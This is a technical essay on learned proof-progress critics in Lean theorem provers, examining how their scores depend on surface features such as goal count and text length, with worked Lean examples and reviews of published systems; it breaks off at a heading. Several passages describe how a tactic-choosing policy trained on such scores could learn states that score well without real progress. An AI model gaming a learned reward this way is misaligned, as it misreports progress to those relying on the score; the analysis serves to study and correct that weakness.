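# How Proof-Progress Critics Rely on Superficial Features of the Tactic State

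## What does a proof-progress critic read, and what does it predict?

A proof-progress critic is a learned model that estimates how close an unfinished formal proof is to completion. Automated theorem provers use critics to decide which of many unfinished attempts should get more computing time. The estimate is useful only to the extent that it reflects the mathematics. But a critic usually reads the proof as printed text, so its estimate can depend on superficial features such as length, layout and number of lines, and a prover can exploit that dependence.

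### Tactics, goals and the printed state

A proof assistant is a program, such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), that checks every step of a formal proof. The user states a theorem and then issues tactics, which are commands that solve the current goal or replace it with new goals. A goal is a statement still to be proved, together with the hypotheses available for proving it. The tactic state is the list of open goals at a given point. The *Proof mode* chapter of Rocq's manual describes the same arrangement, with a conclusion and a local context of named hypotheses in each goal. The critics described below all work with Lean.

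Take three real numbers x, y and c, with 0 ≤ c and x² + y² = 1. The theorem is that neither x² nor y² exceeds 1. In Lean, with a three-step proof:

```lean
example (x y c : ℝ) (hc : 0 ≤ c) (h : x^2 + y^2 = 1) :
    x^2 ≤ 1 ∧ y^2 ≤ 1 := by
  constructor
  linarith [sq_nonneg y]
  linarith [sq_nonneg x]
```

The labels `hc` and `h` name the two hypotheses. The number c plays no part in the conclusion, so `hc` is clutter. Before any tactic runs, Lean prints this state:

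```
x y c : ℝ
hc : 0 ≤ c
h : x ^ 2 + y ^ 2 = 1
⊢ x ^ 2 ≤ 1 ∧ y ^ 2 ≤ 1
```

The sign ⊢ marks the statement to prove, and ∧ means "and". The tactic `constructor` splits the "and" into its two halves:

```
case left
x y c : ℝ
hc : 0 ≤ c
h : x ^ 2 + y ^ 2 = 1
⊢ x ^ 2 ≤ 1

case right
x y c : ℝ
hc : 0 ≤ c
h : x ^ 2 + y ^ 2 = 1
⊢ y ^ 2 ≤ 1
```

Most tactics act on the first goal in the list. `linarith` searches for a contradiction among linear inequalities, and the brackets supply it with an extra fact: `sq_nonneg y` is the library's lemma that y² is at least 0. Since x² = 1 − y², the first goal follows and disappears:

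```
case right
x y c : ℝ
hc : 0 ≤ c
h : x ^ 2 + y ^ 2 = 1
⊢ y ^ 2 ≤ 1
```

The last tactic does the same with x and y exchanged, and Lean prints `no goals`.

Tactics build a proof term, a complete record of the argument, which a trusted component called the kernel checks. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Proofs*, a buggy tactic can therefore cause nothing worse than a confusing error message. This protection depends on the kernel check. *LeanTree* (Kripner, Šustr and Straka, 2025) describes an interface to Lean that originally skipped the check for the results of tactics, and the paper's prover found 12 incorrect proofs that the interface accepted. With the kernel check in place, a bad critic cannot get a false theorem accepted, but it can still misdirect the search.

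### What a legal tactic guarantees

When Lean accepts a tactic, proofs of all the new goals together yield a proof of the old one. The Lean Language Reference states the guarantee in that direction only, and a tactic can turn a provable goal into new goals that can't all be proved.

The tactic `clear` deletes a hypothesis. Running `clear h` at the start of the example gives:

```
x y c : ℝ
hc : 0 ≤ c
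⊢ x ^ 2 ≤ 1 ∧ y ^ 2 ≤ 1
```

Lean correctly accepts deleting `h`, because any proof that works without `h` also works with it. But without `h` the statement is false (x = 2 is a counterexample), so no further tactics can prove it. The search has to go back to the state before the deletion.

Provers often run into this problem. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) contrasts it with chess and Go, where a poor move need not lose the game. Its prover frequently generated tactics whose subgoals could no longer be proved, then used search budget on those subgoals. *OptProver* (2026) gives a more natural example than a deleted hypothesis. To prove an inequality about two vectors with positive entries, a model splits off the sum of one vector's entries and easily shows that it is non-negative. Without those entries, the rest of the expression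 is no longer guaranteed to be non-negative, so the split ruins the proof. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) counts a tactic as a verified reasoning step whenever Lean accepts it, "even if it does not contribute to closing the proof". That is correct as a statement about soundness, but it also shows how little acceptance by Lean has to do with progress.

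Now run `clear hc` at the start instead:

```
x y c : ℝ
h : x ^ 2 + y ^ 2 = 1
⊢ x ^ 2 ≤ 1 ∧ y ^ 2 ≤ 1
```

No useful information is lost, because c appears nowhere else and a proof can always set c = 0 to recover the hypothesis. The same three tactics still complete the proof.

A *display edit* is a tactic or printing option, such as `clear hc`, that changes the printed state but leaves an equivalent problem. A *lossy edit* is a legal tactic, such as `clear h`, that makes the state look simpler by discarding information the proof may need. Whether a use of `clear` is a display edit or a lossy edit depends on the goal, so a list of harmless and harmful tactics would not separate the two.

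### What the score means

Some critics predict the number of steps remaining in a proof. These include LeanProgress (2025) and Reaper-1, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, trained both to choose tactics and to score states. To train the scoring, they take proofs that the search has found and Lean has verified, and label each state with the number of tactics left. The model learns to place a state in one of 32 bins. In a test on miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems, the critic's predictions mostly made proofs shorter. When Wang and colleagues fixed every predicted value at zero, the prover solved 193 of the 244 problems instead of 195, and on the 193 that both versions solved, its proofs averaged 17.4 tactics instead of 16.5.

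The number of steps left in a proof depends on how they are counted, though. AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system described in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), gives a reward of −1 for each tactic and counts only the longest branch when a goal splits, so by its count the running example starts 2 steps from the end, not 3. If the proof is written as `constructor <;> linarith [sq_nonneg x, sq_nonneg y]`, where `<;>` applies the second tactic to every goal the first one produces, the same theorem is 1 step from the end.

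A dead end has no sensible step count. Reaper-1 learns its values from successful proofs, so its training data has no labelled examples of states like the one after `clear h`, and any value it gives such a state is an extrapolation. *LEVER* (Jain, Yao and colleagues, 2026) assigns a false goal infinite cost in its theory of proof search, but in its implementation a language model reads the open goal and picks one of seven finite bins for the remaining cost or proof length.

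Other critics output a probability of success, which handles dead ends better because they can be scored zero. The critic in the 2022 HyperTree system estimated the probability that a goal was provable. Its training labels were 1 for goals the search had solved, 0 for goals where every tactic had failed, and the search's own estimate for other well-explored goals. *VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a general-purpose language model, without special training, to estimate the probability that a few more steps will complete each partial proof. The search favours states with high scores, gives a bonus to those it has visited less, and drops those the critic rates as infeasible.

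Acharya and colleagues also had the critic estimate whether a search would prove each theorem that simple sampling had failed to prove, and compared its estimates with the results. With Claude Haiku 5.5 as the model, the search solved 2 of the 23 theorems rated below 0.1 and 25 of the 35 rated higher. With GPT-6 Luna, it solved 1 of 29 and 35 of 49. The low-rated theorems got a smaller search budget, which might have made the critic look better than it was, but rival methods with full budgets solved at most two of them. The estimates therefore help predict which theorems a search will solve. They are weaker evidence that the critic can judge proof states, since a model can be good at spotting theorems that a search won't solve and still misjudge which of two partial proofs of the same theorem is further along.

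A third sort of critic learns only a preference between two states. Li, Tian and Wang (2026), in *Compile to Compress*, train one on pairs from a system that repairs failed proofs. Within a successful series of repairs, the later state should score above the earlier one, and starting afresh should score above any attempt outside the series. The model outputs a single number per state, but the training constrains only the differences between numbers, so a score has no meaning by itself. Each state contains the problem, a whole failed proof and the compiler's messages, so this critic is closely related to a tactic-state critic but not strictly one. The critic of InternLM2.5-StepProver learned preferences over actual tactic states.

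A comparison can also come from prompting a language model. *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) asks one which of two failed proofs is the better starting point for refinement. The prompt defines progress partly by which proof has fewer remaining problems.

A critic that only ranks states during search affects which states get computing time, and a wrong score does no harm after the search ends. If training instead uses the score as a shaping reward (an extra reward for intermediate steps) for the policy (the model that chooses tactics), the policy learns to produce states that score well, whether or not a proof follows. *REAP* falls between these two cases. Late in training, Wang and colleagues keep at most two successful proofs per theorem, those with the lowest estimated cost at the root. The critic's scores feed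 into that estimate, so they have some influence on which proofs the policy imitates, but only among proofs that Lean has already verified.

### What the critic reads

Lean represents a goal as a data structure, but most critics receive it as text generated by the pretty printer. AlphaProof observes the state as a pretty-printed string. In *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026), an open prover, the critic's input is the same kind of string, split into tokens, plus a marker indicating that the output should be a value instead of a tactic. *Aristotle* (2025) uses one model and one prompt for both tactics and values, and the prompt also includes the proof so far and, if one exists, an informal proof. Jain and colleagues mention two exceptions, systems that make predictions about search using simple linear models and a limited set of features taken from Lean's structures.

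Lean can print the same proof state in many ways. Han, Rute and colleagues (2021), in *Proof Artifact Co-Training for Theorem Proving with Language Models*, recorded Lean terms both as printed and in fully elaborated form, which includes a large amount of type information that Lean normally infers silently. The Lean Language Reference's *Reading Proof States* describes some of the settings that control printing. By default, Lean replaces all but the simplest proofs inside a goal with a placeholder, along with any terms nested beyond a depth of 50. Labels such as `case left` typically come from the names of constructors or their fields, and hypotheses that the user never named get a machine-generated name followed by a dagger. Changing a setting or a name changes the text without changing the problem. Two different goals can also print identically if they differ only inside a hidden term.

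Any change to the text of a state can change the critic's score, but whether it does has to be tested. Some designers clearly had equivalent states in mind. Kripner and Straka randomly rename and reorder the hypotheses in their training examples, but they did not test how this affects the critic; they ablated only a method of sampling tactics. Their search also discards any tactic that leads back to a goal already on the path, ignoring differences in names, order and spacing. In a representative run, this removed 18% of otherwise valid tactics, so tactics that change nothing of substance are common even when they aren't rewarded. *REAP* has a similar filter but compares the printed states, so a tactic that only renames a hypothesis should pass it. `clear hc` should pass both filters because it removes a hypothesis.

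A *surface feature* is a property of the printed state that a program can compute without interpreting the mathematics: the number of open goals, the length of the text, the number of hypotheses, or the presence of familiar notation. The table below gives counts for the running example. Character counts exclude line breaks, hypothesis counts exclude the variables x, y and c, and the last column follows AlphaProof's longest-branch rule.

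| State | Open goals | Hypotheses | Characters | Tactics still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 63 | 2 |
| After `constructor` | 2 | 4 | 121 | 1 |
| After the first `linarith` | 1 | 2 | 61 | 1 |
| Start, then `clear hc` | 1 | 1 | 53 | 2 |
| Start, then `clear h` | 1 | 1 | 42 | no proof exists |

The correct first move doubles the number of goals and nearly doubles the length of the text. The two deletions leave the same number of goals and hypotheses, so those counts cannot distinguish them. A critic that prefers shorter states would favour the fatal deletion, which produces the shortest state in the table.

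None of this shows that any actual critic makes the mistake. For that one needs a standard to hold the score against, and the right standard is the policy's real chance of finishing the proof. Write V(s) for the critic's score of state s on a scale from 0 to 1, and p(s) for the chance that the policy completes a proof from s within its budget. An edit turns s into s′. *Over-reliance* is a change in the score, caused by a surface feature, that exceeds the real change in that chance:

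V(s′) − V(s) > p(s′) − p(s)

for a score that rises, with the inequality reversed for one that falls. (A critic that predicts steps needs the same comparison in steps.) Suppose `clear hc` lifts the score from 0.6 to 0.8 while the policy's chance stays at 0.6. The excess is 0.2. After `clear h` the chance is zero, so any rise at all is over-reliance. A score that failed to move would be wrong as well, but that fault is insensitivity.

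The definition uses the policy's chance of finding a proof, rather than whether the goal is provable, because the policy generally reads the same text as the critic. Removing an unneeded hypothesis with `clear hc` may help the policy find the proof, in which case a somewhat higher score is correct.

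## Why would a critic learn surface features, and how much do they predict on their own?

A critic can learn to prefer short states from ordinary training data, because in successful proofs the states near the end tend to look simpler than the earlier ones.

### What successful proofs teach

A tactic usually closes at most one goal, unless it uses a combinator such as `<;>`, so a state with g open goals usually needs at least g more tactics. In the running example, the states have 1, 2, 1 and 0 open goals, with 3, 2, 1 and 0 tactics left. The two counts match from the split onwards. States with more goals also tend to be longer when printed, because Lean repeats the hypotheses for every goal. Both features therefore help a critic predict its training labels, so training pushes it to use them.

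The trouble comes from the states that are missing. Suppose a critic predicts the number of remaining steps n from the printed state x, and its training minimises squared error on states from successful proofs. Its best possible prediction is then

E[n | x, the state lies on a successful proof],

the average number of remaining steps among successful states that print as x. Dead ends such as the state after `clear h` never meet that condition, so training can't separate a critic that checks for the needed hypothesis from one that counts characters. On successful proofs the two might make nearly the same predictions. This argument shows only that training permits the mistake.

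Useless steps cause a smaller problem. If a recorded proof starts with `clear hc`, the state before it gets the label 4 and the state after it gets 3, as if the step had made progress, although the same three tactics finish both. Keeping only short proofs removes much of this problem. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *InternLM2.5-StepProver*, noticed that some proofs their search found contained many irrelevant steps, and they kept searching for shorter ones to train on.

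During a search, a critic scores a very different mix of states than it saw in training. Wu and colleagues spent 21,364 CPU days searching for proofs of problems that a model had translated into Lean, and 98.5% of that time went to problems that remained unsolved. Most of the states in such a search belong to attempts that never finish. *Learn from Failure* (An, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the same mismatch for models that choose tactics. A propositional logic model trained on both failed attempts and correct paths solved more unseen theorems, with less trial and error, than models trained only on correct paths.

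### Adding failures to the data

Failed states help train a critic only if they resemble the good ones. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), which uses a proof environment called Peano, assigns the value 1 to states in the completed proof and 0 to a random set of other states. Random states can differ from good ones in many ways, including length, so a critic can often tell them apart without learning what went wrong.

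*HunyuanProver* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2024) instead labels each node of the search tree +1 if it leads to a finished proof and −1 if not. The training data therefore includes wrong turns that the policy actually takes, but a provable state also gets −1 if the search never finished it. A feedback loop is also possible, because each round's critic guides the search that produces the next round's data. A critic that scores short states higher would influence which states the next critic trains on. The critic for repaired proofs in *Compile to Compress*, by Li and colleagues, is trained in similar rounds. Neither paper tests for such a loop.

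*Aristotle* has the hardest negative examples. Its critic trains on proven states and on nearby states that the search either disproved or failed to prove after significant effort. The search can also try to prove a goal's negation. After `clear h`, it could prove the negation with x = 2, and the state left by the deletion would then enter the training data as a negative example. A critic needs examples like this to unlearn a preference for short states, though the paper does not measure whether this critic relies less on surface features.

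### Path pairs and sibling pairs

The InternLM2.5-StepProver critic, a 1.8-billion-parameter model, was trained on pairs of tactic states, with one state in each pair labeled as preferred. In a path pair, both states come from the same successful proof, and the preferred state is the one nearer the end. In a sibling pair, the two states result from applying different tactics to the same parent state, and the preferred state is the one on the successful proof, while the other did not lead to a proof.

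The four states of the running example make six path pairs. The rule "prefer the shorter text" gets five of them right and fails only where `constructor` doubles the number of goals. "Prefer fewer goals" gets four right and one wrong, with one tie. Three of the pairs contain the finished state, which prints as `no goals`, so a critic could get those right by recognising two words. Wu and colleagues cut such pairs to 10% of their original number. Of the three pairs without the finished state, the length rule gets two right, one of them by two characters.

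A critic can learn the opposite from sibling pairs. If the policy had tried `clear h` at the start, the two-goal, 121-character state after `constructor` would be preferred to the one-goal, 42-character state after the deletion. But when a sibling fails because a bad rewrite left a long, messy expression, the shorter state is again the preferred one. How often each case occurs depends on which bad tactics the policy tends to propose, and Wu and colleagues don't break their pairs down this way. They justify sibling pairs by treating the failed state as a detour from which the proof can still reach the good state. That isn't possible after `clear h`, although the pair is still in the right order.

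The final training set had 454,000 pairs. On 6,510 test pairs from miniF2F, the critic chose the right state 78.0% of the time. There is no figure for a length rule on the same pairs, so we can't tell how much of the critic's accuracy a length rule could match. The paper acknowledges the wider difficulty: "We do not have a stable metric to measure critic models".

The critic did help the search. With 256 attempts per problem, the prover solved 59.4% of miniF2F's test problems when the policy's probabilities ordered every attempt, and 65.9% when the critic ordered half of them. The abstract of the ICML 2025 version, also titled *InternLM2.5-StepProver*, reports the same gain. Some of the gain may come from variety, since two search orders reach different states even if neither is better. The critic's searches also found longer proofs, averaging 4.44 steps against 1.66 for the policy's searches,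 so the critic was not confining the search to theorems with very short proofs.

### What simple features predicted in GamePad and HolStep

Training a model on surface features alone is one way to measure how much they predict. *GamePad* (Huang, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2018) did roughly this in Coq, using 83,478 states from 1,602 lemmas in the formal proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem. Each state was labelled close (fewer than 5 steps), medium (6 to 19) or far (more than 20), according to the size of the remaining human proof. All the states from a lemma went into the same data split, so a model could not score well by recognising a lemma from training.

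Huang and colleagues used a support vector machine, a standard classifier, as their simple baseline. Its inputs included the size of the context, the size of the goal, the number of hypotheses, and the smallest edit distance between a hypothesis and the context, by which they presumably meant the goal. The neural models, a GRU and a TreeLSTM, built up a representation of each expression from its parts. They tried two versions of the states, one fully explicit and one without the arguments that Coq can infer.

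| Predictor | Accuracy, explicit terms | Accuracy, inferable arguments removed |
|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest class | 53.7% | 53.7% |
| Support vector machine | 57.4% | 57.5% |
| GRU | 65.3% | 65.7% |
| TreeLSTM | 68.4% | 66.3% |

The simple features predict only a little on their own. On explicit terms, a classifier using them makes 8% fewer errors than always guessing the most common class, while the TreeLSTM makes 32% fewer. However, a GamePad state is a single goal with its hypotheses, so the classifier could not use the number of open goals, the feature most directly linked to the number of steps left.

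The TreeLSTM's extra 11 points may reflect mathematical understanding, but there are other possible explanations. The model can't be using layout or variable names, because it works on syntax trees and renaming a variable does not change its representation. But it learns a separate vector for each named constant, and certain constants may appear more often in long proofs. Related lemmas with the same vocabulary can also fall on both sides of the split. A neural network can also estimate the size of a tree, so the model may use the simple features as well as whatever else it has found.

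Removing the inferable arguments shrank the average context from about 4,000 nodes to 1,000 and changed the neural models' accuracy by about two points at most. This suggests that the extra nodes aren't needed for prediction, but it doesn't show that a trained model ignores them, because Huang and colleagues trained separate models on the two versions. They did not test what a model relies on, which would require changing a feature of its input while keeping the mathematical problem the same. The labels also describe human proofs, and a state's difficulty depends on who or what is trying to prove it.

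On a different task, Kaliszyk, Chollet and Szegedy (2017), in *HolStep*, trained classifiers to predict whether an intermediate statement was used in the final proof of a theorem. Half of the statements were, so guessing gives 50%. The best model given only the statement reached 83% accuracy, and so did the best model also given the conjecture (the theorem being proved). Even logistic regression on individual characters or tokens reached 71%. So these models predicted whether a statement would be useful without using any information about the theorem being proved, and Kaliszyk and colleagues concluded that they were "doing simple pattern matching".

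The useful statements in HolStep were longer on average than the useless ones, at 95 tokens against 77, so a model that relied on length would have learned to prefer longer statements. The classifiers were small even by the standards of 2017, and Huang and colleagues cite later work that did better on this kind of task by replacing variable names with positions. The result is still a reason to be cautious about accuracy figures, because a classifier can score well on a proof-related task while ignoring something any mathematician would need to know.

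### How LeanProgress learned to count steps

In *LeanProgress*, George, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter language model to predict the number of steps left in a Lean proof. They collected proofs with an existing prover, ReProver, and kept the shortest when it found several for the same theorem. Each state's label was the number of steps left in that proof, so all the labels came from successful proofs, as in GamePad.

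Most of these proofs were very short, with a mean of 2.47 steps, so a critic could have done quite well by always predicting one or two. George and colleagues therefore kept only 1% of the data from proofs of 1 to 5 steps, 30%, 50% and 70% from successively longer groups, and all of the data from proofs of 21 steps or more. This raised the mean length to 10.1 steps. Rebalancing makes a constant guess much less effective, but it doesn't add any dead ends to the data.

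Given only the current state, the model predicted the exact number of remaining steps 62.5% of the time, with an average error of 5.08 steps. Adding the tactics used so far raised accuracy to 75.8% and reduced the average error to 3.15 steps. According to the paper, past tactics help because they reveal the proof's strategy, such as repeated use of logarithms.

That may be right, but the gain is odd, because what remains to be proved depends on the current state, however the proof got there. *Aristotle* likewise describes the history in its own prompt as theoretically unnecessary, and includes it because it reduces circular attempts. ReProver itself does not see the history, so the strategy can't directly affect which tactic it chooses next.

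Part of the gain could come from the rebalancing. Suppose that in the raw data a certain kind of state is equally likely to be 2 or 22 steps from the end. If no tactics have come before it, the whole proof has 2 or 22 steps. The sampling keeps 1% of the 2-step proofs and all of the 22-step proofs, so 22 becomes a hundred times as likely as 2. If 20 tactics have come before it, the whole proof has 22 or 42 steps, and the odds stay even because the sampling keeps all proofs of either length. The number of past tactics therefore helps to predict the label because of the sampling, not the mathematics. This assumes that the percentages apply to the length of the whole proof, as the paper's description suggests. Training a model on the state plus only the number of past tactics would show how much of the gain comes from counting. George and colleagues did not do this, or report a baseline that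 uses only goal count or length.

Lean inserts the placeholder `sorryAx` where an expression is missing or doesn't make sense. In one of the paper's screenshots, the theorem's conclusion has become such a placeholder, so there is nothing meaningful left to prove, and the model predicts one remaining step. But in another screenshot the state is full of these placeholders and the model predicts ten steps, so the first example is weak evidence that placeholders lower the prediction.

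### What happened when critics ranked the states

To use the predictions in a search, George and colleagues gave each state s the score

C(s) = αN(s) + (1 − α)P(s).

N(s) is higher when the critic predicts fewer remaining steps, and P(s) is the policy's log-probability for the tactics leading to s. The search always expands the state with the highest score. With α = 0, which leaves the critic out, it proved 41.4% of test theorems from Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib. It proved 45.2% with α = 0.2 and 44.5% with α = 0.5. With α = 1, where the critic alone ranked the states, it proved 18.5%.

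Reliance on surface features would explain that collapse. If the critic gave low step counts to states that had merely lost information, the search would spend its two minutes per theorem on dead ends. But there are several other explanations:

- The critic may do badly on dead ends for reasons unrelated to length or goal count, since it never saw any in training.
- Its errors may be too large for the job. Neighbouring states often differ by only a step or so, and even in the range of 1 to 5 steps the average error is more than one step.
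- The predictions are whole numbers, so many states must tie. At lower α, the policy's probabilities break the ties.
- Each extra tactic lowers the total log-probability, which discourages the search from following one branch for too long. At α = 1 that brake is gone.

The overhead of running the critic isn't a good explanation, because the search also runs the critic at α = 0.5. The pass rates alone aren't enough to distinguish between the remaining explanations. That would require looking at the states the critic-only search preferred.

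Ranking by predicted distance can improve proof search. In *HunyuanProver*, Li and colleagues replaced the policy's confidence with a critic that predicts remaining steps, and the pass rate on miniF2F rose from 64.75% to 68.44%, or nine more problems out of 244. Their critic first predicts a broad range, such as 1 to 32 steps, then narrows it. The search compares the broad ranges before the exact numbers, so a small error matters less. The search budget was also far larger than LeanProgress's. Li and colleagues still warn that any bias in the critic hurts this kind of search, and *MPS-Prover*, which describes a later system, starts from the same concern.

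In *Predicting the Next State Is Not Enough*, Choudhary (2026) compared rules for ordering states in a proof search, keeping the policy and budget fixed. One handwritten rule used only surface features, preferring states with fewer goals and breaking ties in favor of shorter text. The search solved 304 of 987 Lean theorems with this rule, compared with 308 when it used the policy's own score.

As a control, neural networks with random weights solved 303.7 on average, with individual runs from 294 to 310. A meaningless order therefore did about as well as a sensible one in this set-up, so the rule's 304 is not evidence that goal count and length track progress. The result does show that following them wasn't disastrous, at least with a policy that nobody had trained to produce tactics that exploit the rule.

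The trained networks solved fewer theorems in the search than the random ones. Choudhary's main model learned to predict a numerical representation of the state that a tactic produces, then scored each real successor by how well it matched the prediction. It is related to a progress critic but is not one, because its training involved no measure of distance to the end of the proof. In a test, it picked the recorded successor from among 16 other states of the same theorem 50.2% of the time, against 7.1% for random weights, but in the search it solved only 282.3 theorems on average. A second trained model was right 31.6% of the time in the same test and solved 289.7.

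This makes LeanProgress's 18.5% less surprising. A learned order can be worse than an uninformative one, even when the model does well on recorded proofs. Choudhary suggests that a successor may be easy to predict because it keeps its parent's surface form, even if it isn't a good state from which to finish the theorem. The experiment could not separate this from the effect of unfamiliar states, or from differences in how strongly each scoring rule favours long paths.

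## When does the number of open goals misreport progress?

The handwritten rule in Choudhary's experiment put states with fewer open goals first. This is clearly right at the end, because a proof is complete when no goals remain. Earlier, the count can rise as the proof gets closer to completion, and it can fall without any progress.

### Two ways to get from one goal to two

In the running example, `constructor` raises the number of open goals from one to two but cuts the number of tactics left from three to two. A critic that treats more goals as more work would therefore lower its score after this correct first move. *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* confirms that `constructor` splits any "and" goal in two by applying `And.intro`.

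This would be easy to correct if extra goals always came from useful splits, but they don't. The tactic `by_cases h0 : c = 0` divides a proof into the case where c is 0 and the case where it isn't. Since c has nothing to do with the theorem, running it at the start produces two copies of the original goal, each with one more useless hypothesis:

```
case pos
x y c : ℝ
hc : 0 ≤ c
h : x ^ 2 + y ^ 2 = 1
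h0 : c = 0
⊢ x ^ 2 ≤ 1 ∧ y ^ 2 ≤ 1

case neg
x y c : ℝ
hc : 0 ≤ c
h : x ^ 2 + y ^ 2 = 1
h0 : ¬c = 0
⊢ x ^ 2 ≤ 1 ∧ y ^ 2 ≤ 1
```

Each copy needs three tactics, so the number of tactics left rises from three to six. The goal count goes from one to two, as it did after `constructor`.

Useful splits can greatly increase the number of open goals. Kripner and colleagues give the example of proving that n·m = 0 exactly when n = 0 or m = 0. Their tactic `cases n <;> cases m` considers separately whether each number is zero, which turns one goal into four. This is a reasonable first step because each new goal is more specific than the original.

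### Several problems behind one goal

A single goal can also contain a lot of work. Suppose the goal is A ∧ B ∧ C ∧ D and each part can be proved with one tactic. Lean reads the goal as A ∧ (B ∧ (C ∧ D)), so `constructor` splits off only A. If the prover splits off and closes one part at a time, the number of open goals goes 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0. If it separates all four parts at once with `refine ⟨?_, ?_, ?_, ?_⟩`, the number goes 1, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0.

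Just after A is closed, the first proof has one open goal, B ∧ C ∧ D, and needs five more tactics, while the second has three open goals and needs three more. A critic that goes by the number of open goals would score the first higher.

A prover can also lower the printed count without doing any mathematics. Lean has focusing tactics, which limit a block of the proof to one goal. In the running example, a prover could follow `constructor` with a block for the left half, starting with `case left =>` or a bullet (`·`). According to the textbook, Lean hides the other goals inside a `case` block, so the state prints as the single goal x² ≤ 1. After `linarith` closes it, no goals remain in the block, although half of the theorem is still unproved. The other half reappears when the block ends, but a critic that reads only the state inside the block cannot detect it.

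This probably affects training data too. The Lean Language Reference recommends bullets "whenever a tactic line results in more than one new subgoal", so many of the tactics in well-styled human proofs run inside focused blocks. If a dataset records states inside these blocks and labels them with the number of steps left in the whole proof, a state with one visible goal may get almost any label. A critic trained on such data should learn to put less weight on the number of visible goals. It might then misjudge states from a search that applies tactics without blocks, where every open goal is visible. No one seems to have tested this.

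When a critic receives the whole list of goals, it has to score them together, and the search can't reach the last goal until it has closed the others, because most tactics act on the first. *LeanTree*, a tool by Kripner and colleagues, splits the state into goals that the search can prove in any order. The critic then usually receives one goal at a time, so the number of open goals can't directly distort its score, but the search needs a rule for combining the scores.

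### Goals that share a variable

Some goals can't be solved independently because they share a metavariable, a hole for the proof to fill later. The lemma `Nat.le_trans` states that if n ≤ m and m ≤ k, then n ≤ k. Kripner and colleagues apply it to the goal 2 ≤ 5. The goal doesn't determine m, so Lean puts the metavariable ?m in its place. The new goals are 2 ≤ ?m and ?m ≤ 5, plus a third, created for technical reasons, which is to supply the number itself.

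Suppose the prover closes the first goal with `exact Nat.le_refl 2`, the fact that 2 ≤ 2. This sets ?m to 2. The third goal disappears because ?m is now known, and the second becomes 2 ≤ 5. The count has dropped from three to one, but the remaining goal is the theorem the proof started with.

The prover could instead close the first goal with a proof that 2 ≤ 7. The count again drops from three to one, but the remaining goal is 7 ≤ 5, which is false.

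The same drop can also be real progress. In an example from Lean's textbook, the hypotheses are x = y, y = z and z = w, and the goal is x = w. Applying transitivity gives three goals, and closing the first with x = y leaves only y = w, which takes one fewer hypothesis to prove than the original goal. To tell these cases apart, a critic has to compare the remaining goal with the hypotheses.

### An early reward based on the count

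Provers used goal counts before they used large neural critics. *Monte Carlo Connection Prover* (Färber, Kaliszyk and Urban, 2016) describes a prover that searches for proofs in first-order logic with the connection calculus, a tableau-style method in which each step closes a branch of the proof or opens new ones. The prover makes many short, partly random proof attempts and scores the state where each one ends. One part of the score is the ratio of open subgoals to subgoals opened so far. The paper's reason for using this ratio is that the number of open subgoals goes to zero towards the end of a proof. It doesn't state explicitly whether a lower ratio gives a higher score, but presumably it does.

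The ratio handles `constructor` better than the plain count does. If every goal that has ever appeared counts as opened, the running example has ratios of 1/1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0/3, which fall at every step. But the useless case split on c also lowers the ratio from 1 to 2/3. A prover that opened and closed ten trivial goals alongside one hard goal would lower it to 1/11 without making progress on the hard one.

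The system solved 49 problems with a constant reward and 64 with guidance. Besides the ratio, the guidance included statistics on which literals had been easy to prove before and a preference for small clauses, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the ratio.

Another of their experiments relied on the count more directly. After each random attempt, the prover added only the state with the fewest subgoals to its search tree. It solved just 14 problems, which surprised Färber and colleagues. This isn't a clean test of the count, because the method also discards every other way of closing the branch, so a bad choice is permanent. Shared variables may have made bad choices common. A state in this calculus consists of a set of goals and one substitution for all their variables, so closing one goal can make another unprovable, as with 7 ≤ 5 above. The state with the fewest goals might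 well contain such an unprovable goal.

Similar preferences survive in recent systems, including MPS-Prover's handwritten rule favouring the state with the fewest cases.

### Leanabell-Prover-V2's reward for closing goals

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, tried the goal count as a training reward. Their models, with 7 billion parameters, write a whole Lean proof, read the verifier's error messages and then revise it. The main reward depended on whether the proof succeeded. In an appendix, they describe adding a reward for each tactic:

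R = max(0, 1 − goals after / goals before)

Closing the only goal earns 1, and closing one of two earns 1/2. A tactic that doesn't reduce the number of open goals earns 0. Because this is a fixed formula rather than a learned critic, the experiment shows what happens when a prover trains on the goal count, but it doesn't measure how much any critic depends on that count.

The formula gives no reward to `constructor` or to two of the three tactics in the paper's sample proof, which shows that moving the line y = −3x + 5 down by 3 gives y = −3x + 2. The proof introduces x, substitutes the definition of the line, and then calls `ring` to do the algebra. The first two steps leave the number of open goals at one, which the paper describes as "no progress made". `ring` gets the full reward of 1, even though it would have failed without those steps.

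During training, the prover received this bonus only when Lean accepted the complete proof, so it couldn't earn the bonus by deleting a needed hypothesis and getting stuck. The bonus could only favour some correct proofs over others.

Ji and colleagues tested the bonus on miniF2F with 32 attempts per problem:

| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 63.1% |
| Success and failure rewards only | 68.4% |
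| With the goal-count bonus | 67.2% |
| With a bonus for powerful tactics | 68.0% |
| With a bonus based on the number of tactics | 69.2% |

The result was 1.2 points lower with the goal-count bonus, a difference of about three problems out of 244. Ji and colleagues give one figure for each setting and report no repeated runs. For other provers with the same number of attempts, they quote standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.7 points, so a gap of this size between two single results could easily be chance. Differences between training runs would add noise. The experiment therefore gives no reason to use the bonus and is only weak evidence that the bonus does harm.

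The small gain in the last row is even harder to interpret because the paper describes shorter proofs as more elegant, but the formula as printed gives longer proofs a higher reward. Ji and colleagues chose the simple rewards and left open whether Lean's detailed feedback could support better ones. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* later used such feedback to reward individual tactics for being correct, not for reducing the number of goals.

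### What the formula pays for

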